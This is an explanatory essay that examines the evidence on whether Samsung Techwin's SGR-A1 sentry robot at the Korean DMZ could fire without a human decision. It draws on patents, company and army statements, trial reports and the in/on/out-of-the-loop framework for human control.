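# Could Samsung's SGR-A1 sentry gun at the Korean border fire without a human decision?

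## The robot and what "firing autonomously" means

The SGR-A1 is a stationary sentry robot that combines cameras, software that picks out people, and a machine gun. The South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed it with Korea University for the demilitarized zone (DMZ), the strip of land that separates North and South Korea. Engineers, scholars and journalists have written that the robot could select and shoot a person by itself. Samsung Techwin and the South Korean military have answered that a human must order each shot. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of people using "autonomous" to mean different things.

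The South Korean government began funding the project in 2003, and the developers had prototypes by 2006. The commerce ministry presented the robot to the press on 28 September 2006. UPI (2006) reported that the military planned to test several units and then deploy hundreds along the border and at other installations in late 2007. Samsung expected to sell 1,000 in the first year at $200,000 each, according to iTnews' *Samsung develops gun-toting robo-guard*. The defence ministry was more cautious, and its spokesman, Shin Hyun-don, promised only to review the operational requirements before any adoption. The army's trial at a DMZ guard post did not begin until June 2010, according to Army Technology. Samsung Techwin passed to the Hanwha group in 2014, according to SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots*. The press reports of 2006 and 2007, from which many later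 accounts take their specifications, therefore describe a prototype and a plan.

### Why South Korea wanted a robot sentry

Guarding the DMZ takes many soldiers, and South Korea expected to have fewer. The South Korean government's *Defense White Paper 2006* (2006) described the defence ministry's plans to shrink the armed forces from 680,000 troops to 500,000 by 2020 and to replace the outpost guard system, which dated from the Korean War, with brigades that would use "advanced guard systems" and fewer guards. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) reported that the South had 655,000 troops and the North 1.2 million, and that a falling birth rate would make it hard for the South to maintain its numbers.

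Officials tied the robot to this shortage from the start. Lee Jae-hoon, head of the commerce ministry's industrial policy office, said at the unveiling that it could help with the expected drop in manpower, and defence officials told UPI that robots would relieve tens of thousands of border guards by 2011. IEEE Spectrum, the engineering magazine, suggested that conscription, then two years, could become much shorter. In *A Study on Operational Concept of Military Guard and Surveillance Robots*, Seo, Lee and Hwang (2008) of the Korea Military Academy proposed that fixed robots take over soldiers' daily guard duty. The shortage has outlasted the project. Shin (2026), in *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall*, reports that the defence ministry is again considering robots for the front line, this time in noncombat roles such as surveillance and logistics.

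Samsung Techwin also sold the robot on the grounds that people make poor sentries. Its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak told *Stars and Stripes*, in remarks that We Are The Mighty reprinted, that soldiers fall asleep and lose concentration. On its old website, quoted on the veterans' page *DMZ Tech & Robots*, the company also cited severe weather.

Nobody seems to have expected the robot to stop an invasion. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ*, from March 2007, pointed out that ordinary infantry weapons would quickly destroy a fixed machine-gun post, so in a full-scale war the robot would serve mainly as a tripwire. Its everyday work would be to spot infiltrators.

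### The machine, part by part

The robot is 1.2 metres high and weighs 117 kilograms. Samsung Techwin's sales brochure, *Samsung SGR Series*, describes how the parts fit together and calls the armed model the SGR-1. The company also offered that model to airports, pipelines and power plants, so the model described there may differ in some details from the units the army received.

A surveillance module searches the ground with a low-light camera and a thermal camera, which detects body heat in the dark. A separate tracking module has its own low-light camera, a lamp to illuminate the target and a laser rangefinder to measure its distance. The two modules work independently, so the robot can follow one person while searching for others. Pattern-recognition software distinguishes humans from animals and objects. According to the brochure, the tracking module can pick its target "either automatically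 or through manual selection".

Accounts differ on how the robot challenges people. iTnews described a microphone and speakers through which it could exchange passwords with soldiers, and *DMZ Tech & Robots* puts the distance for giving the password at ten metres. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, adds that the robot can recognize surrender, for instance when a person drops a weapon and raises both hands. The Register found no mention of a warning in Samsung's material and wrote of a "seeming lack of speakers or mikes". Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ* states as fact that the robot will have no speaker, but it resembles The Register's piece closely enough to suggest that it drew on it. The brochure lists an acoustic device that lets staff talk to intruders from a distance. The press descriptions of a "challenge" could fit either an automatic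 password check or an operator using a loudspeaker.

If the person fails the challenge, the possible responses are an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire from a Daewoo K3, a 5.56 mm light machine gun. The brochure lists the weapon station as optional and describes its use as "remote operation". The robot has a wired or wireless link to a control centre, where the operating software includes a "Firing Control" function.

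The published ranges disagree, sometimes by a factor of eight:

| Source | What the figure measures | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPI | observing | 2.4 miles (about 4 km) | 1.2 miles (about 2 km) |
| The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* | telling people from vehicles | 1.2 miles (about 2 km) | half the daytime figure |
| iTnews | identifying targets | 2.5 miles (about 4 km) | around half the daytime figure |
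| Velez-Green | spotting targets | 2 miles (3.2 km) | 1 mile (1.6 km) |
| Tom's Hardware | detecting movement with a colour camera | 500 m | not given |
| iTnews | shooting | over 2 miles (3.2 km) | not given |
| Velez-Green | shooting | 800 m | not given |

Much of the disagreement about the cameras arises because the figures measure different things. UPI and The New York Sun both reported the commerce ministry's announcement, and their figures are compatible. The robot could detect something at four kilometres and recognize it as a person at two. *Border Protecting Robot*, a student's summary of the specifications (Lai, 2007), similarly gives detection at four kilometres by day and tracking at two. The claim that the robot could recognize a human at four kilometres probably comes from confusing detection with recognition. The 500-metre figure applies to a single camera.

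The best figure for the gun's range is 800 metres, about the effective range that armies usually give for a light machine gun of this calibre. The bullets carry much farther, but not with useful accuracy. According to Velez-Green, the robot can spot someone at two miles, so the claim that it can shoot that far probably comes from confusing the sensor's range with the gun's. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* repeated the error in 2010, and a robotics paper, *On effective human robot interaction based on recognition and association* (2018), describes the robot as automatically shooting people at four kilometres.

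### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify them by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes three arrangements. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon can deliver force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, a person can override what the machine does. With the human *out* of the loop, the machine selects targets and fires without human input. A weapon fires autonomously when it fires at a target it selected itself, with no human decision about that target. This happens only in the last two arrangements.

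Selecting a target is simpler in the DMZ than almost anywhere else. No civilians live in the stretch that the robot would cover, and according to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human there as an enemy. The software therefore has to distinguish people from animals such as deer, and perhaps check a password, but it doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Suppose a man walks south through the zone at night. The thermal camera detects him at two kilometres, the software classifies him as human somewhat later, the tracking module follows him, and he fails the challenge.

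- **Human in the loop.** The robot alerts the control centre and waits. An operator looks at the video, perhaps speaks to the man, and orders fire or does not. The human decision falls between the failed challenge and the first shot, and it concerns this man.
- **Human on the loop.** The robot opens fire after the failed challenge unless the operator stops it. The operator may step in before the first shot or halfway through a burst, but the shooting does not depend on anyone's having decided anything about this man.
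- **Human out of the loop.** The robot opens fire and nobody is supervising. The last human decision was to switch it on and set the area it covers, possibly hours earlier, when nobody knew that the man existed.

If the operator does nothing, for example because he is asleep or the cable is cut, the gun fires in the second and third arrangements but not in the first, where a human is in the loop.

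The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is harder to draw, and a sentry gun is the standard difficult case. *Warfare*, an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, considers a gun that will engage anything moving within a set area once a commander switches it on. Although the commander can also switch it off, the entry classifies the gun as an out-of-the-loop weapon because it selects and engages its targets once activated. It adds that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine", but acknowledges that the difference between the two categories is generally one of degree.

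Velez-Green labels the same gun differently, calling the SGR-A1 an on-the-loop system because of reports that it can select and engage targets while a nearby operator can turn it off. He describes two ways to turn it off, a "soft kill" signal sent from a distance and a "hard kill" switch on the machine itself. Two authors can therefore have the same information and agree about the hardware, yet one may call the gun "on the loop" and the other "out of the loop".

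Whether an off switch gives a human control over the robot depends on whether an operator is standing by and how much time they have. The encyclopedia entry is right that a switch alone settles very little, but it goes too far if its answer means that supervision never counts. At five kilometres an hour, the man in the example needs 24 minutes to cover the two kilometres to the robot. If the control centre gets an alert when the camera first finds him, and the robot holds its fire until he is close, an attentive operator has ample time to switch it off. Once the gun starts firing, there is little time to intervene. The K3 fires up to 1,000 rounds a minute, so it can fire more than thirty before an operator who takes two seconds to react switches it off. Velez-Green accepts that the off switch might not save the first people the robot wrongly shot at, and claims only that it would prevent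 a larger number of deaths.

The robot is bought to save manpower, which also makes it harder to supervise closely. Assigning one operator to each robot would save few soldiers. Velez-Green expects one person to watch several screens, which saves more soldiers but leaves less attention for each screen.

Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee much thought. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* describes an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes the system recommends. The operator formally makes every decision but exercises hardly any judgment.

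### Capability, configuration and practice

All these labels describe how a weapon is set up and used, but the dispute over the SGR-A1 is often about its design. There are three separate questions: what the design could do (capability), what the delivered units were set up to do (configuration), and what soldiers did with them (practice).

Suppose Samsung's engineers built a mode in which the tracking software fires the gun, but the army took delivery with that mode locked, and soldiers in the control centre ordered every shot. An engineer who said "it can fire by itself" and an officer who said "a soldier decides" would both be right, because the engineer would be describing the gun's design and the officer its use at the border.

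"Capability" can mean that an automatic firing mode exists and somebody has only to select it (the strong sense), or that somebody could write one (the weak sense). The SGR-A1 easily meets the weak sense, since the brochure describes a tracker that can select targets automatically and a gun that fires on a remote signal, and only the software to connect them is missing. *DMZ Tech & Robots* seems to use the weak sense when it describes the machine as more of a remotely operated weapon than a robot, but one that "could be programmed" to engage automatically anyone coming from the north. The Firearm Blog reported that Samsung Techwin obtained a patent for an "automatic shooting mechanism and robot", but the patent is also evidence of capability at most.

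Each question needs different evidence. The best evidence of capability would be design documents or the engineers' own descriptions. Contracts, acceptance tests and software settings would show how the robot was configured, but only as of a particular date, because an update can change the configuration. Evidence of practice would come from standing orders, operators' testimony, or footage from the robot's recorder, which according to Tom's Hardware stores up to 60 days of video.

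Some statements do contradict each other. If a company spokesman says that the robot *cannot* fire on its own, he is describing the machine, not the soldiers' orders. His statement is false if an engineer has correctly described an automatic firing mode in the same version.

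## The evidence that it could fire by itself

Samsung Techwin described automatic firing in a patent application nearly seven months before the robot was unveiled. The Korean application, filed on 3 March 2006, was for a device that works the safety and trigger of a gun. The company filed a US application in 2007 and split a second one off from it in 2009. The US patent office granted the second in January 2011 as number 7,866,247, *Automatic shooting mechanism and robot having the same*. This is probably the patent that The Firearm Blog reported. The database Justia lists it under Samsung Electronics, but the patent record gives Samsung Techwin as the owner.

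### What the patents describe

The device has two solenoids, which are coils that move a metal rod when current flows through them. The first pushes the gun's safety pin into the firing position, against a spring. The second pushes one end of a small lever, whose other end presses the trigger. The gun can fire only while both coils have current. If the power fails, springs put the safety back on and release the trigger.

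All this works the same way whether a soldier or a computer switches on the current. The abstract lists both "remote shooting and unmanned shooting". "Unmanned" could mean only that nobody stands at the gun, and a soldier might still press a button in a bunker, or it could mean that nobody decides to shoot.

The full description supports the second reading. "Remote shooting" already covers the soldier in the bunker, so "unmanned shooting" would add nothing if it meant the same. According to the patent's description, the current for the trigger solenoid comes from "a user or a predetermined control mechanism". The description later contrasts a user at a remote location with shooting "according to a predetermined control algorithm". The first phrase makes the control mechanism an alternative to the user as the source of the current that pulls the trigger, which doesn't fit a reading where the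 algorithm only aims the gun and the user still orders the shot. The engineers also complained that in older sentry systems a user had to switch the gun from safe to fire, and they wanted a mechanism that could do it automatically.

The engineers didn't describe the algorithm itself. A controller inside the robot analyses the images, recognizes and tracks the target and controls the shooting, but they gave no rule for when it should open fire on somebody it has recognized. They also described no way for the robot to issue a challenge, check a password or recognize surrender. They didn't need any of this to get their patent, because the main claims, which define what a patent protects, cover the solenoids, springs and lever. A narrower claim adds a controller "for controlling shooting of the gun", without specifying whether it waits for an order. Patent lawyers also tend to draft broadly,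 and they can mention an algorithm alongside a user even if nobody intends to write one.

It's also unclear how closely the patented robot matches the SGR-A1, which the patent never names. The layout is much the same, with a wide-angle camera that watches the ground and a second camera that moves with the gun and keeps it pointed at the target. But both cameras in the patent are low-light cameras, and the thermal camera in Samsung Techwin's brochure is missing. A related US application, *Sentry robot*, published in 2007, is closer to the brochure in one respect, because its tracking sensor moves independently of its search sensor. Its abstract describes a robot that "can automatically shoot at a target", but the granted patent's abstract has almost the same words, so the application is hardly separate evidence. The application's claims concern cameras and tracking.

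The patents are first-hand evidence only of capability. They show that in 2006 the engineers wanted software to be able to pull the trigger and had designed the hardware for it. This is more than capability in the weak sense but less than capability in the strong sense, which requires a finished automatic mode. A patent granted in 2011 still describes an idea from 2006 or 2007, because US law forbids adding new matter to an application split off from an earlier one.

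The safety and the trigger have separate solenoids, so a human could also control one and the software the other. For example, a soldier could release the safety at dusk and leave the trigger to the controller. If the gun then fired at a man who walked into view at three in the morning, no human would have decided to shoot him. An account that says a soldier "arms" or "unlocks" the gun therefore doesn't settle whether it fires autonomously.

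The Tribune-Review's 2013 article *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reported the view of unnamed experts that an operator could hack into the robot and let it make its own lethal decisions. The newspaper also printed the company's statement that a human must decide. The experts meant only the weak sense, that the robot could be altered to fire by itself, since an operator would hardly need to hack a robot that already had an automatic mode.

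### "Should" and "could"

Samsung Techwin may once have said that the gun could fire by itself. Gibson (2010), a freelance journalist, wrote that the company openly advertised the robot's autonomy in 2006, and that the robot could detect, question and fire on an intruder without a human operator. Such an advertisement would be an admission by the manufacturer, but Gibson paraphrases it without quoting any of its wording. Press accounts of the 2006 prototype did say it could shoot automatically, but in the same sentence as the mistaken two-mile range, so whoever wrote it was not being careful about what the gun could do.

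*A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007), published in IEEE Spectrum in March of that year, described a robot that could fire its machine gun "if necessary". Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built the robot, told the magazine that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human", not the machine. Velez-Green, who quotes the remark, infers from it that the robot *can* make the decision, even though it should not. He treats the remark as one of the first reports that the SGR-A1 could work with a human on the loop.

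The inference fails because people sometimes rule out things a machine cannot do anyway. A judge can say that a jury, not a computer, should decide whether a defendant is guilty without implying that the courthouse has a computer able to convict people. Yoo may have been stating the principle that led his team to leave the mode out. If he spoke Korean, translation could matter too, because the usual Korean way of saying "should" can also mean "must", and "must be made by a human" sounds much more like a description of a robot that waits for orders.

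The remark is still weak evidence that the robot had an automatic mode. If it had no such mode, Yoo could have said that it couldn't fire on its own, as a company spokesman did in 2010. That answer would have been shorter and more reassuring. Suppose an engineer would choose Yoo's words six times in ten if the robot had the mode, and four times in ten if it didn't. A reader who started at even odds should then think it 60 per cent likely that the robot had the mode. I invented these numbers, but I doubt that anyone could defend a pair that made the remark decisive.

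Yoo's word "ultimate" further weakens the inference. The robot makes earlier decisions, such as whether a shape is a person and which person to follow, and a human who then makes the ultimate decision is in the loop. Taken literally, the remark is about who should decide, which is a question of practice. It also dates from three years before the army's trial, so it cannot show how the units at the border were set up.

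### The 2008 report for the US Navy

The plainest statement that the SGR-A1 could fire without a human decision is in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). It says that a soldier can fire the gun manually or the robot can fire it "in fully-automatic (autonomous) mode".

The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University wrote the report, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for it. One online encyclopedia wrongly credits it to the university's "Naval Department", which makes it sound like the work of military engineers. Lin is a philosopher, and Bekey had written a textbook on autonomous robots. The report covers the risks and ethics of military robots in general, with one paragraph on the SGR-A1 in a survey of existing machines.

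That paragraph cites no source. Neither does the nearby account of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. But the US Navy operates the Phalanx, and its research office was paying for the report, so somebody would probably have caught a mistake about the Phalanx. A mistake about a South Korean prototype could more easily have gone unnoticed.

Lin and colleagues may have had a good informant. In their preface they thank Frank Chongwoo Park, of Seoul National University, among many others for helpful discussions, but they don't say what they discussed with him. They may equally have relied on the press accounts of 2006 or on the *Sentry robot* application, in which case their sentence adds no new evidence. They may also have misunderstood their source. "Fully automatic" ordinarily describes a gun that keeps firing while somebody holds the trigger, and the K3 is fully automatic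 in that sense whoever fires it. Lin and colleagues clearly meant more than that, because they added "autonomous" and contrasted the mode with a soldier's firing, but their source may have meant only the ordinary sense.

A few pages later they place armed guards that challenge visitors among "future scenarios", and ask under what conditions such guards would have authority to kill. This doesn't contradict the earlier passage, because a guard at a factory gate must tell visitors from intruders, whereas they noted that in the DMZ everyone counts as an enemy. Still, if they knew of a working sentry that could challenge and shoot people by itself, one might have expected them to mention it there.

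### Who repeated the claim

By 2015 the claim seemed to have wide support. Velez-Green wrote that the 2008 report "confirms" the autonomous function, and that the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, The Atlantic, the BBC, NBC and The Verge do too. These sources confirm it only if they had independent ways of knowing.

*Cyber and Drone Attacks May Change Warfare More Than the Machine Gun* (Andersen, 2012) is an interview in The Atlantic with the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. Andersen asked what set the SGR-A1 apart from earlier weapons, and Taddeo replied that it could decide to fire "without having to wait for a signal from a remote operator". The magazine was therefore reporting Taddeo's belief, and Andersen had come across the robot in Taddeo's own work.

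In *Information Warfare*, Taddeo says the robot has "an automatic mode" but cites no source for it, although a footnote supports the preceding remarks about Israeli border robots. Taddeo's description of the camera and software follows the abstract of Kumagai's article almost word for word, but that abstract doesn't mention an automatic mode, so Taddeo must have got it elsewhere, perhaps from the 2008 report. Taddeo also presents the SGR-A1 as new because humans had until then decided when robotic weapons fired. This is wrong, since Lin and colleagues had already described the Phalanx as finding, tracking and shooting at missiles automatically. The error suggests that Taddeo was using the robot as an illustration and had not studied such weapons closely.

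The Atlantic had also published a piece by Lin, which he announced as *My CIA briefing on robot ethics* (2011). In it, he included robots on the borders of Israel and South Korea among those with fully automatic modes. He had already made much the same claim in the 2008 report, which he co-wrote.

Velez-Green names Arkin without quoting him. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 paper by Marchant, Allenby and nine others, including Arkin and Lin, mentions the development of an armed platform for the Korean DMZ, citing only Arkin's own book. The paper also lists weapons that already fire without direct human supervision, from the Phalanx to anti-personnel mines, and the Korean platform is not among them. It may have been left out because it was still in development, so the omission is weak evidence against an automatic mode, but the paper does not confirm that one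 existed. Arkin told the Tribune-Review in 2013 that robots "can certainly be programmed to make life-or-death decisions", but he was talking about robots in general.

Velez-Green cites the *International Review of the Red Cross* without naming an author. The journal's summer 2012 issue included *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012), which argues for a ban. In describing the weapons at issue, Asaro writes that gun turrets and sentries "might be similarly automated" in the near future. If this is the article Velez-Green meant, that passage supports only the weak sense of capability. Asaro also had a connection to the 2008 report, whose preface thanks him and Arkin.

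The remaining reports on Velez-Green's list are from the BBC, NBC and The Verge. He doesn't quote them or identify their sources, so his list gives no reason to count them as independent evidence.

Only the patents and Yoo's remark come from people who had certainly worked on such a robot. They come from different people, since the granted patent names Tae-jin Son and Jun-yeoul Ko as its inventors, but all three men worked on Samsung's side. Outside the company, there is one firm assertion from 2008, which gives no source, and a second from Taddeo that may derive from it. None of the later statements on Velez-Green's list can be shown to rest on independent knowledge of the robot. Velez-Green himself called the reports "reliable" but then conceded that "we cannot be sure" the robot has an autonomous function.

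## The denials, and what was installed at the border

Samsung Techwin denied at least three times between 2007 and 2013 that the SGR-A1 would shoot without a human decision, and a South Korean officer backed the company up in 2013. Only one of these statements, from 2010, plainly denies that the gun was capable of doing so.

### What the company and the army said

In 2007 the magazine Popular Science reported that Samsung insisted "a person must engage a key before hitting SGR-A1's 'fire' button". Velez-Green, who quotes the sentence, left out some words just before "a person", so the original may have contained a qualification. The same person turns the key and presses the button, which puts a human in the loop, but it's less clear whether the gun could fire in any other way. The key and button may be only the controls on the operator's console, and the gun could also have an automatic mode,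 as Lin and colleagues claimed a year later. The word "must" counts against that reading, but it may be the magazine's word and not Samsung's.

The Register had described a similar sequence in March 2007: the robot alerts its human overseers, and they decide on a response.

Huh Kwang-hak, the company's spokesman, went further in 2010, saying the robots could carry out surveillance automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". If that was true of every version of the robot, Lin and colleagues were wrong. But Huh may have been speaking only of the robots the army had just installed, and Samsung Techwin could have disabled an automatic mode in those before delivery.

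One online encyclopedia presents Huh's sentence as a reply to Popular Science, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the magazine's article was three years old by then. The sentence very probably first appeared in the US military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*. Computerworld, which took its story from that newspaper, printed nearly the same sentence without quotation marks, and We Are The Mighty credits other remarks by Huh to the same newspaper. The mistake may come from Velez-Green, who set the two denials side by side and wrote that Huh "corroborated this report".

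The newspaper's article described the robots as "more drone than Terminator in concept" and said that people in a nearby command centre operated them remotely. Summer Wine (2010) copied out its opening on 12 July in *Machine-gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ*, a post on a forum for English teachers in Korea. But the story changed as others retold it. A blog post five days later, *South Korea's SGR-1 Machine-Gun Robots* (2010), quotes Huh on soldiers who fall asleep and then states that the robots "are able to fire automatically on targets" and must have a human operator's permission to attack. Anyone who copied only the first half of that sentence would have made it seem to confirm that the gun could fire without a human decision.

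Both statements from 2013 come from the Tribune-Review. Alex Pazos was Samsung Techwin's director of application engineering in Latin America, where the company used unarmed versions of the robot. He said that for the lethal part, "somebody has to turn on a trigger or put a key in". This is weaker than the 2007 statement because it allows a key instead of a trigger, and a soldier who only puts a key in may be arming the gun rather than choosing whom to shoot.

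Lieutenant Colonel Kang Moon Ho, a military spokesman, said that a soldier must decide whether to fire. Because he was speaking for the robot's user, his statement is best read as describing how the robot is used.

### What Samsung Techwin offered its customers

Samsung Techwin's brochure leaves the shooting to a person, even though a company has less reason to understate a weapon's abilities when selling it than when answering a reporter. According to the brochure, when an intrusion calls for immediate action, "the operator can provide suppression" until a strike team arrives. Other sales literature, quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest*, calls the robot a "remote controlled system" that is "unparalleled for quick response".

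The brochure emphasizes speed, and an automatic firing mode would react faster than any operator, so a seller who had one would be tempted to mention it there. But the brochure uses the word "automatically" only for selecting and tracking targets.

I would give the brochure only limited weight, because it was also meant for civilian customers. Few airports would want a gun that chooses its own targets, so the company could have left an automatic mode out of its commercial model, or out of its advertising. The brochure supports the denials fairly well for the robot on general sale, but less well for the one the army tested.

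### Whether they could have admitted it

Velez-Green gives the denials little weight. He argues that even if the robot could fire by itself, neither Samsung Techwin nor South Korea could admit it. To explain why, he cites Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who said that the South Koreans got "a lot of bad press about having autonomous killer robots".

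The company had a motive to deny that the mode existed. If it would have issued the same denial either way, Huh's statement isn't evidence for or against the mode. The remaining evidence is the patents, Yoo's remark about who "should" decide, and the unsourced claim of 2008. The company's motive adds nothing to that evidence, though it's easy to mistake it for a sign that the mode existed.

The timing also weakens his argument. He blames the bad press largely on groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. According to the Tribune-Review, Human Rights Watch issued its report condemning these weapons in 2012, and members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots met in London in April 2013. Their pressure could have influenced Pazos and Kang, but it can't explain what Samsung told Popular Science in 2007. The lurid headlines after the 2006 unveiling may have made the company careful, but that is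 a different and probably weaker motive.

South Korea also had a reason to admit to any automatic mode. Velez-Green argues that waves of attackers could overwhelm operators who have to approve every shot, so a gun that can fire without approval would deter North Korea better. But it would do so only if North Korea knew or suspected that it could fire this way. A government with such a gun would have had to weigh bad press abroad against the deterrent benefit. It could also have avoided both an admission and a lie by saying nothing. Kang told the Tribune-Review that the robots' cost and the manner of their deployment were confidential, and he could have said the same about who fires them.

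Human Rights Watch (2012) captioned a photograph of the robot "a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon", which could fire "if a human grants the command". This agrees with Samsung's account, even though Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organization that had no motive to protect the company and would have gained from saying the opposite. But it may have taken the company's word for it, so the caption does not independently confirm Samsung's account.

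### What the army tried out

The earliest test on record may not have involved the SGR-A1. *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), an article on the military news and commentary site StrategyPage, reported that South Korea had halted its plans to replace guards with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test that ended in autumn 2007. The sensors had failed to detect people crossing the zone. The article names no source.

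The failure StrategyPage reported closely resembles a better-documented one from about the same time. Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* describes a network of cameras and sensors that the military began as a pilot project under President Roh Moo-hyun, who left office in early 2008. Samsung S1, a separate company from Samsung Techwin, was one of the contractors. The military judged all the contractors' systems "unsuitable" and then relaxed its requirements. StrategyPage, which blamed "Samsung, and several sub-contractors", may have confused the two projects.

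The camera network did go into service, and its false alarms suggest a practical reason for having a soldier decide whether to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found in 2020 that each company's outpost had about 320 false alarms a day, or one every four and a half minutes on average. Birds and strong wind could trigger one. Yang notes that the Joint Chiefs wanted to justify buying a replacement, so they had no reason to play the problem down. The SGR-A1's software was supposed to tell people from animals and may have done much better. Still, an army with this experience would have been cautious about letting any sensor fire a machine gun.

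The SGR-A1's trial began in June 2010. Agence France-Presse reported that the army had installed a unit costing 400 million won, about $330,000, at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. The robot alerted a command centre when it sensed a possible threat. An operator who couldn't identify the intruder over the audio or video link could order the robot to fire its machine gun or a 40 mm grenade launcher. This kept a human in the loop, but the rule was loose because failing to identify the intruder was grounds for firing.

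Army Technology and Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) gave much the same account. Both credit the South Korean news agency Yonhap, as Agence France-Presse does, so the three count as one report. Gizmodo's *South Korea's DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* gives the same price and location and adds nothing independent. *Stars and Stripes* did its own reporting and also described remote operation, so two accounts agree on how the robots were operated during the trial. Agence France-Presse described one unit, while *Stars and Stripes* wrote of "a number of" them. Officials refused to tell the newspaper how many there were.

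The army planned to finish the tests by the end of 2010 and, if they succeeded, to put robots at guard posts along the whole 250 kilometres. Neither the army nor Samsung Techwin seems to have published the result, in Korean or in English. In May 2013 the Tribune-Review, citing company spokesman Ji Sun Lee, reported that Samsung Techwin still planned to deploy armed robots in the DMZ. By then the company had sold unarmed ones to Peru for port security. If the trial had led straight to deployment along the border, a spokesman would probably not have called it a plan two and a half years later. The wording could be explained by secrecy or by a trial that did not lead to deployment.

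Later writers were more confident that the robots had been deployed. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that "multiple units are reported to now be operational", without identifying the reports, and We Are The Mighty describes the robots as "now deployed". StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) dates the installation of unmanned guard towers to sixteen years earlier, the year of the trial. All of these accounts could be repeating the 2010 news, so they don't establish that the army ever went beyond a trial.

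Other robots have since gone through trials. After the sale to Hanwha, the renamed Hanwha Techwin promoted two mobile robots for the DMZ, according to Shephard Media's *Unmanned tech to patrol DMZ*. Dominguez and Cazalet, in *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*, describe six-month trials of a robot on rails and of software that analyses video and sound. Shukla, in *Hyundai Rotem delivers MPUGVs to RoK Army*, reports that the army received just two unmanned surveillance vehicles after another six months of trials. A report that the army has "deployed" a robot at the border can therefore mean that a few machines are on trial there.

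### The other sentry gun

Some claims about automatic guns on the border are about the Super aEgis II, a gun turret from a smaller South Korean company, DoDAAM. It weighs about 200 kilograms, against 117 for the SGR-A1, and usually carries a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun instead of a 5.56 mm light one. StrategyPage (2020) reports that an operator normally fires it, but that it "can be put on automatic". According to the site, DoDAAM and the South Korean military tested that mode extensively, and the company will modify most of the safety features for a customer who wants the software to fire. It was unclear whether the gun had ever hit anyone in that mode.

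StrategyPage has confused the SGR-A1 with the Super aEgis 2. StrategyPage (2010) reported in July, during Samsung's trial, that South Korea was installing unmanned guard towers. StrategyPage (2011) reused much of that text but called the turrets Super aEgis 2, while also saying they had 5.56 mm machine guns, which is the SGR-A1's calibre. In 2020 the site said DoDAAM had introduced the Super aEgis 2 in 2015, four years after StrategyPage's own article about it.

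StrategyPage's claim that most Super aEgis II guns went to the DMZ needs better support, and so does its account of an incident in May 2020. North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post, and soldiers tried to return fire with a remotely controlled 12.7 mm machine gun, which failed because of a "system problem". StrategyPage identifies the gun as a Super aEgis II. If that's right, DoDAAM's gun was in service at the border a decade after Samsung's trial, and soldiers were giving the orders that day. The military was willing to test an automatic mode on DoDAAM's gun, which makes it slightly more plausible that it would have wanted one on Samsung's, but this isn't evidence that Samsung built one.

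### The army chief's proposal of October 2026

On 21 September 2026 a North Korean mine injured three South Korean service members near the Military Demarcation Line, the border that runs down the middle of the DMZ. Bahk (2026) reports in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* that the army's chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, afterwards told the US commander in Korea, General Xavier Brunson, that "robots and drones should go in instead". Brunson agreed, and both wanted thorough tests first.

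Kim described the conversation on 14 October at a training ground in Yangpyeong, where the army was showing 85 new systems. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) describes drones and unmanned vehicles advancing ahead of the troops to look for threats. The army had set up an experimental unit for uncrewed combat in January and a mixed squad of soldiers and machines in July.

The proposal covers machines that scout and search for mines, so it doesn't rule out that a few fixed guns still stand at guard posts. But sixteen years after the SGR-A1's trial, Kim, the head of the army, spoke of robots in the DMZ as something yet to be arranged. He acknowledged gaps in the technology and warned that a robot could wander across the demarcation line and set off an incident. The army, the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the United Nations Command were still examining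 how to use such machines safely, and Kim said the change would take time.

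## How campaigners and scholars used the case

People on both sides of the debate over banning autonomous weapons used the SGR-A1 as an example. Some of their arguments hold only if the robot can fire without a human decision, while others hold equally well if a soldier orders every shot.

### How the critics described the robot

One online encyclopedia lists Human Rights Watch among the opponents who believe that the SGR-A1 can shoot people unless an operator stops it. But in 2012, the year it published *Losing Humanity*, its report against "killer robots", Human Rights Watch called the robot only a "precursor" that fires on a human's command. The organization's photo caption leaves open whether the robot also had an unused automatic mode.

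Human Rights Watch wanted a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, so it hardly needed the SGR-A1 to be autonomous. A robot that still waits for a soldier's order is a better example for that argument, because the cameras, software and gun already work together and an army would only have to remove the soldier.

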